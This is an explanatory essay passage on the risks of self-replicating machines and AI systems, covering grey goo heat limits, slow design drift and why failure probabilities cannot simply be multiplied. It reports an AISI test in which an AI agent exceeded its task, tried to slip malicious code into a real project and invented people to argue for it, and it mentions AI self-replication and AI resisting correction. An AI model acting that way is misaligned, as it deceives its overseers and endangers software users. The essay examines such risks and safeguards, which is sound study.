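Freitas used the laws of physics to check how fast grey goo could spread. If tiny machines could copy themselves every 100 seconds and nothing else slowed them down, one machine could turn all living things into copies and waste in a little over two hours. But the work releases heat, and the Earth can get rid of only so much of it:

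- Living things have a total mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg.
- At 100 million joules per kilogram, converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules.
- If the Earth's surface were about 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now.
- Getting rid of the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

He chose 4°C because it was close to the smallest change that scientists could detect immediately. Faster machines would make the Earth hotter, so people would notice them sooner. If the surface reached the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. Machines that wasted only a thousandth as much energy could complete that doubling in about 1,000 seconds at the same temperature, but nobody knows how to design them.

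McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that the machines wouldn't have to convert all living matter. If they turned 10% of it into copies and only cut up and stored the rest, they could destroy life about ten times faster, in around two months. Freitas's figures support this objection. His machines would be largely carbon, which makes up only 23% of living matter, yet he calculates the heat as if they had to use the full energy of conversion on all living matter.

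The heat would also come late. In one of his examples, it starts to slow the machines when they have consumed 0.001% of living matter, with about 17 doublings left. Those take seven months, while the 95 or so doublings before them could take less than three hours if each took 100 seconds. In practice, the machines would have to travel, and he estimates that they would need about a month to drift around the world on the wind from a single site.

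Larger robots would give people much more time. If a 100-ton factory and its descendants doubled in number every year, they would need about 36 years to equal the mass of all living things.

However, early detection may not prevent a problem from becoming serious. McCluskey gives AIDS, wildfires and invasions as examples. Freitas thought that defences against runaway replicators were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. He and Merkle therefore oppose abandoning the research. They argue that a ban would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences.

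Programs can spread much faster than robots, but experts told Live Science that moving a large AI model's hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. People would then have to find and shut down every copy, possibly in several countries.

A recent incident gives some evidence on both sides. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with live internet access, and agents went beyond their task in ten of those runs, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human reviewer recognised the code and refused it, and AISI found no real-world harm. But AISI then added monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier, which suggests its previous checks weren't good enough. It had disabled some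 of the usual safety filters for the test, so the ten runs don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### How bad could the harm be?

Joy's contrast between harmless networks and the dangerous physical world is weaker now than in 2000, because software controls more. AISI examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. From December 2024 to July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents take actions such as transferring money, not just read data. If many agents inherited the same fault, they could all make the same bad transfer at once.

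That could be very expensive, but it's far from millions of deaths. To do that much harm, the software would probably have to control physical systems, such as power or water supplies, or be capable enough to keep people from correcting it. An ordinary inherited fault in robots is more likely to lead to a costly recall. A catastrophe would require either a huge population of robots or robots in jobs where a single kind of failure could kill many people.

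Freitas and Merkle offer the more general reassurance that people have always lived with replicators, including insects, horses and bacteria, and have managed the risks. Humanity as a whole has managed them, but replicators have still caused mass deaths, as the bacterium behind the Black Death did.

### Rapid spread and slow drift

An inherited error could lead to disaster quickly, through one change that lets machines multiply out of control, or slowly, through many changes that each seem acceptable.

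| | Rapid spread | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One important part, such as a limit on reproduction | Many small details over many generations |
| What spreads the machines | Their own reproduction | Mostly people, who build, buy and approve them |
| Time to respond | Hours for programs, probably years for large robots | Years in most cases |
| Why people can't stop them | There are too many, or they spread too fast | People depend on them |
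| What would reveal the problem | A sudden rise in numbers or use of resources | Comparison with an early design or an outside standard |

If reviewers accept any new robot whose safety margin is at least 98% of the previous model's, the margin could fall by more than half over 35 generations without any reviewer seeing a drop of more than 2%. Comparing the latest robot with the first would reveal the loss in something easy to measure, like braking distance. But if nobody fully understands the newer designs, people may not know what to compare.

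Joy also worried about dependence on machines. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs. Kaczynski argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions because those decisions work better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy condemned the crimes but thought the argument had some merit.

Limits on reproduction mainly defend against rapid spread. They do little about slow drift, because people willingly supply each generation and approve the next. Slow drift also doesn't require self-replication, so it seems the more plausible danger with current technology. The error in Anthropic's training process, for example, reached three approved models, but someone found it, and its effect may have been small. A catastrophe would require many more generations of missed faults, and people would have to keep relying on the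 machines even as the harm became visible.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Someone who wants to cause harm can design a program to copy itself, leave out the limits and hide it from inspectors, without relying on a chance error. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* therefore treats deliberate release separately from an agent copying itself on its own initiative. An agent acting alone faces additional barriers, and current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting alone.

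But *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that most of the AI agent incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. Both views can be right, because agents do so much ordinary work that they have many chances to make mistakes, while a program that can spread widely is hard to make by accident.

Whether a fault is accidental or deliberate affects which safeguards help. A checksum can catch accidental damage to a description, but someone who changes the description on purpose can calculate a new checksum. Restricting access to essential supplies or computing power can work against both accidents and misuse.

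Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two tiny factories that make the same products. One makes building blocks from simple chemicals and then assembles them. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, so it would be much easier to design it to copy itself. A hostile government would still gain more from the first, because it can also make the blocks. Foresight concludes that self-replication is essentially worthless for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. That's a good point about abuse, but it goes too far for accidents, because self-replication lets a fault in one machine spread to thousands.

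Misuse and accident can also combine. Morris released his worm on purpose, but he didn't intend it to overload the network. Someone who released an AI worm against one company could make the same kind of mistake, and every copy would inherit it.

### Why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied

Several of the five premises are likely to be true together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would probably understate the chance that all five are true. If each had a 10% chance, for example, multiplying would give one in 100,000. When machines reproduce with little human help, more machines can develop faults and fewer people watch each one. A broken receiver can let a machine keep reproducing and also make it harder to stop. A developer who skips tests may also skip other safeguards.

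Suppose there's a 10% chance that the developers of a lineage are careless. If they are, there's a 50% chance that a harmful fault gets into the lineage, a 50% chance that it spreads and a 50% chance that people fail to stop it. If the developers are careful, each of these chances is 1%. Averaged over both cases, each chance is 5.9%, and multiplying the three averages gives about one in 4,900. The correct answer is

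0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 1.25%

or one in 80, which is about 60 times higher.

Other premises make each other less likely. Machines that spread fast are easier to notice. Grey goo, for example, would give off noticeable heat. Suppose 10% of faults make machines spread fast, and people miss 10% of all faults. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that a fault makes machines spread fast and people miss it. But if people miss only 1% of the faults that make machines spread fast, the real chance is 0.1%.

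The risk of catastrophe also depends on how many faults there are and whether they are independent. If a lineage produces a million faults, and each independently has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If instead a single safeguard stops either all million faults or none of them, and has a one in a million chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million. Nobody has measured how strongly these failures are correlated in self-replicating robots or in AI systems, so any single figure for the risk of catastrophe is mostly a guess about that correlation.
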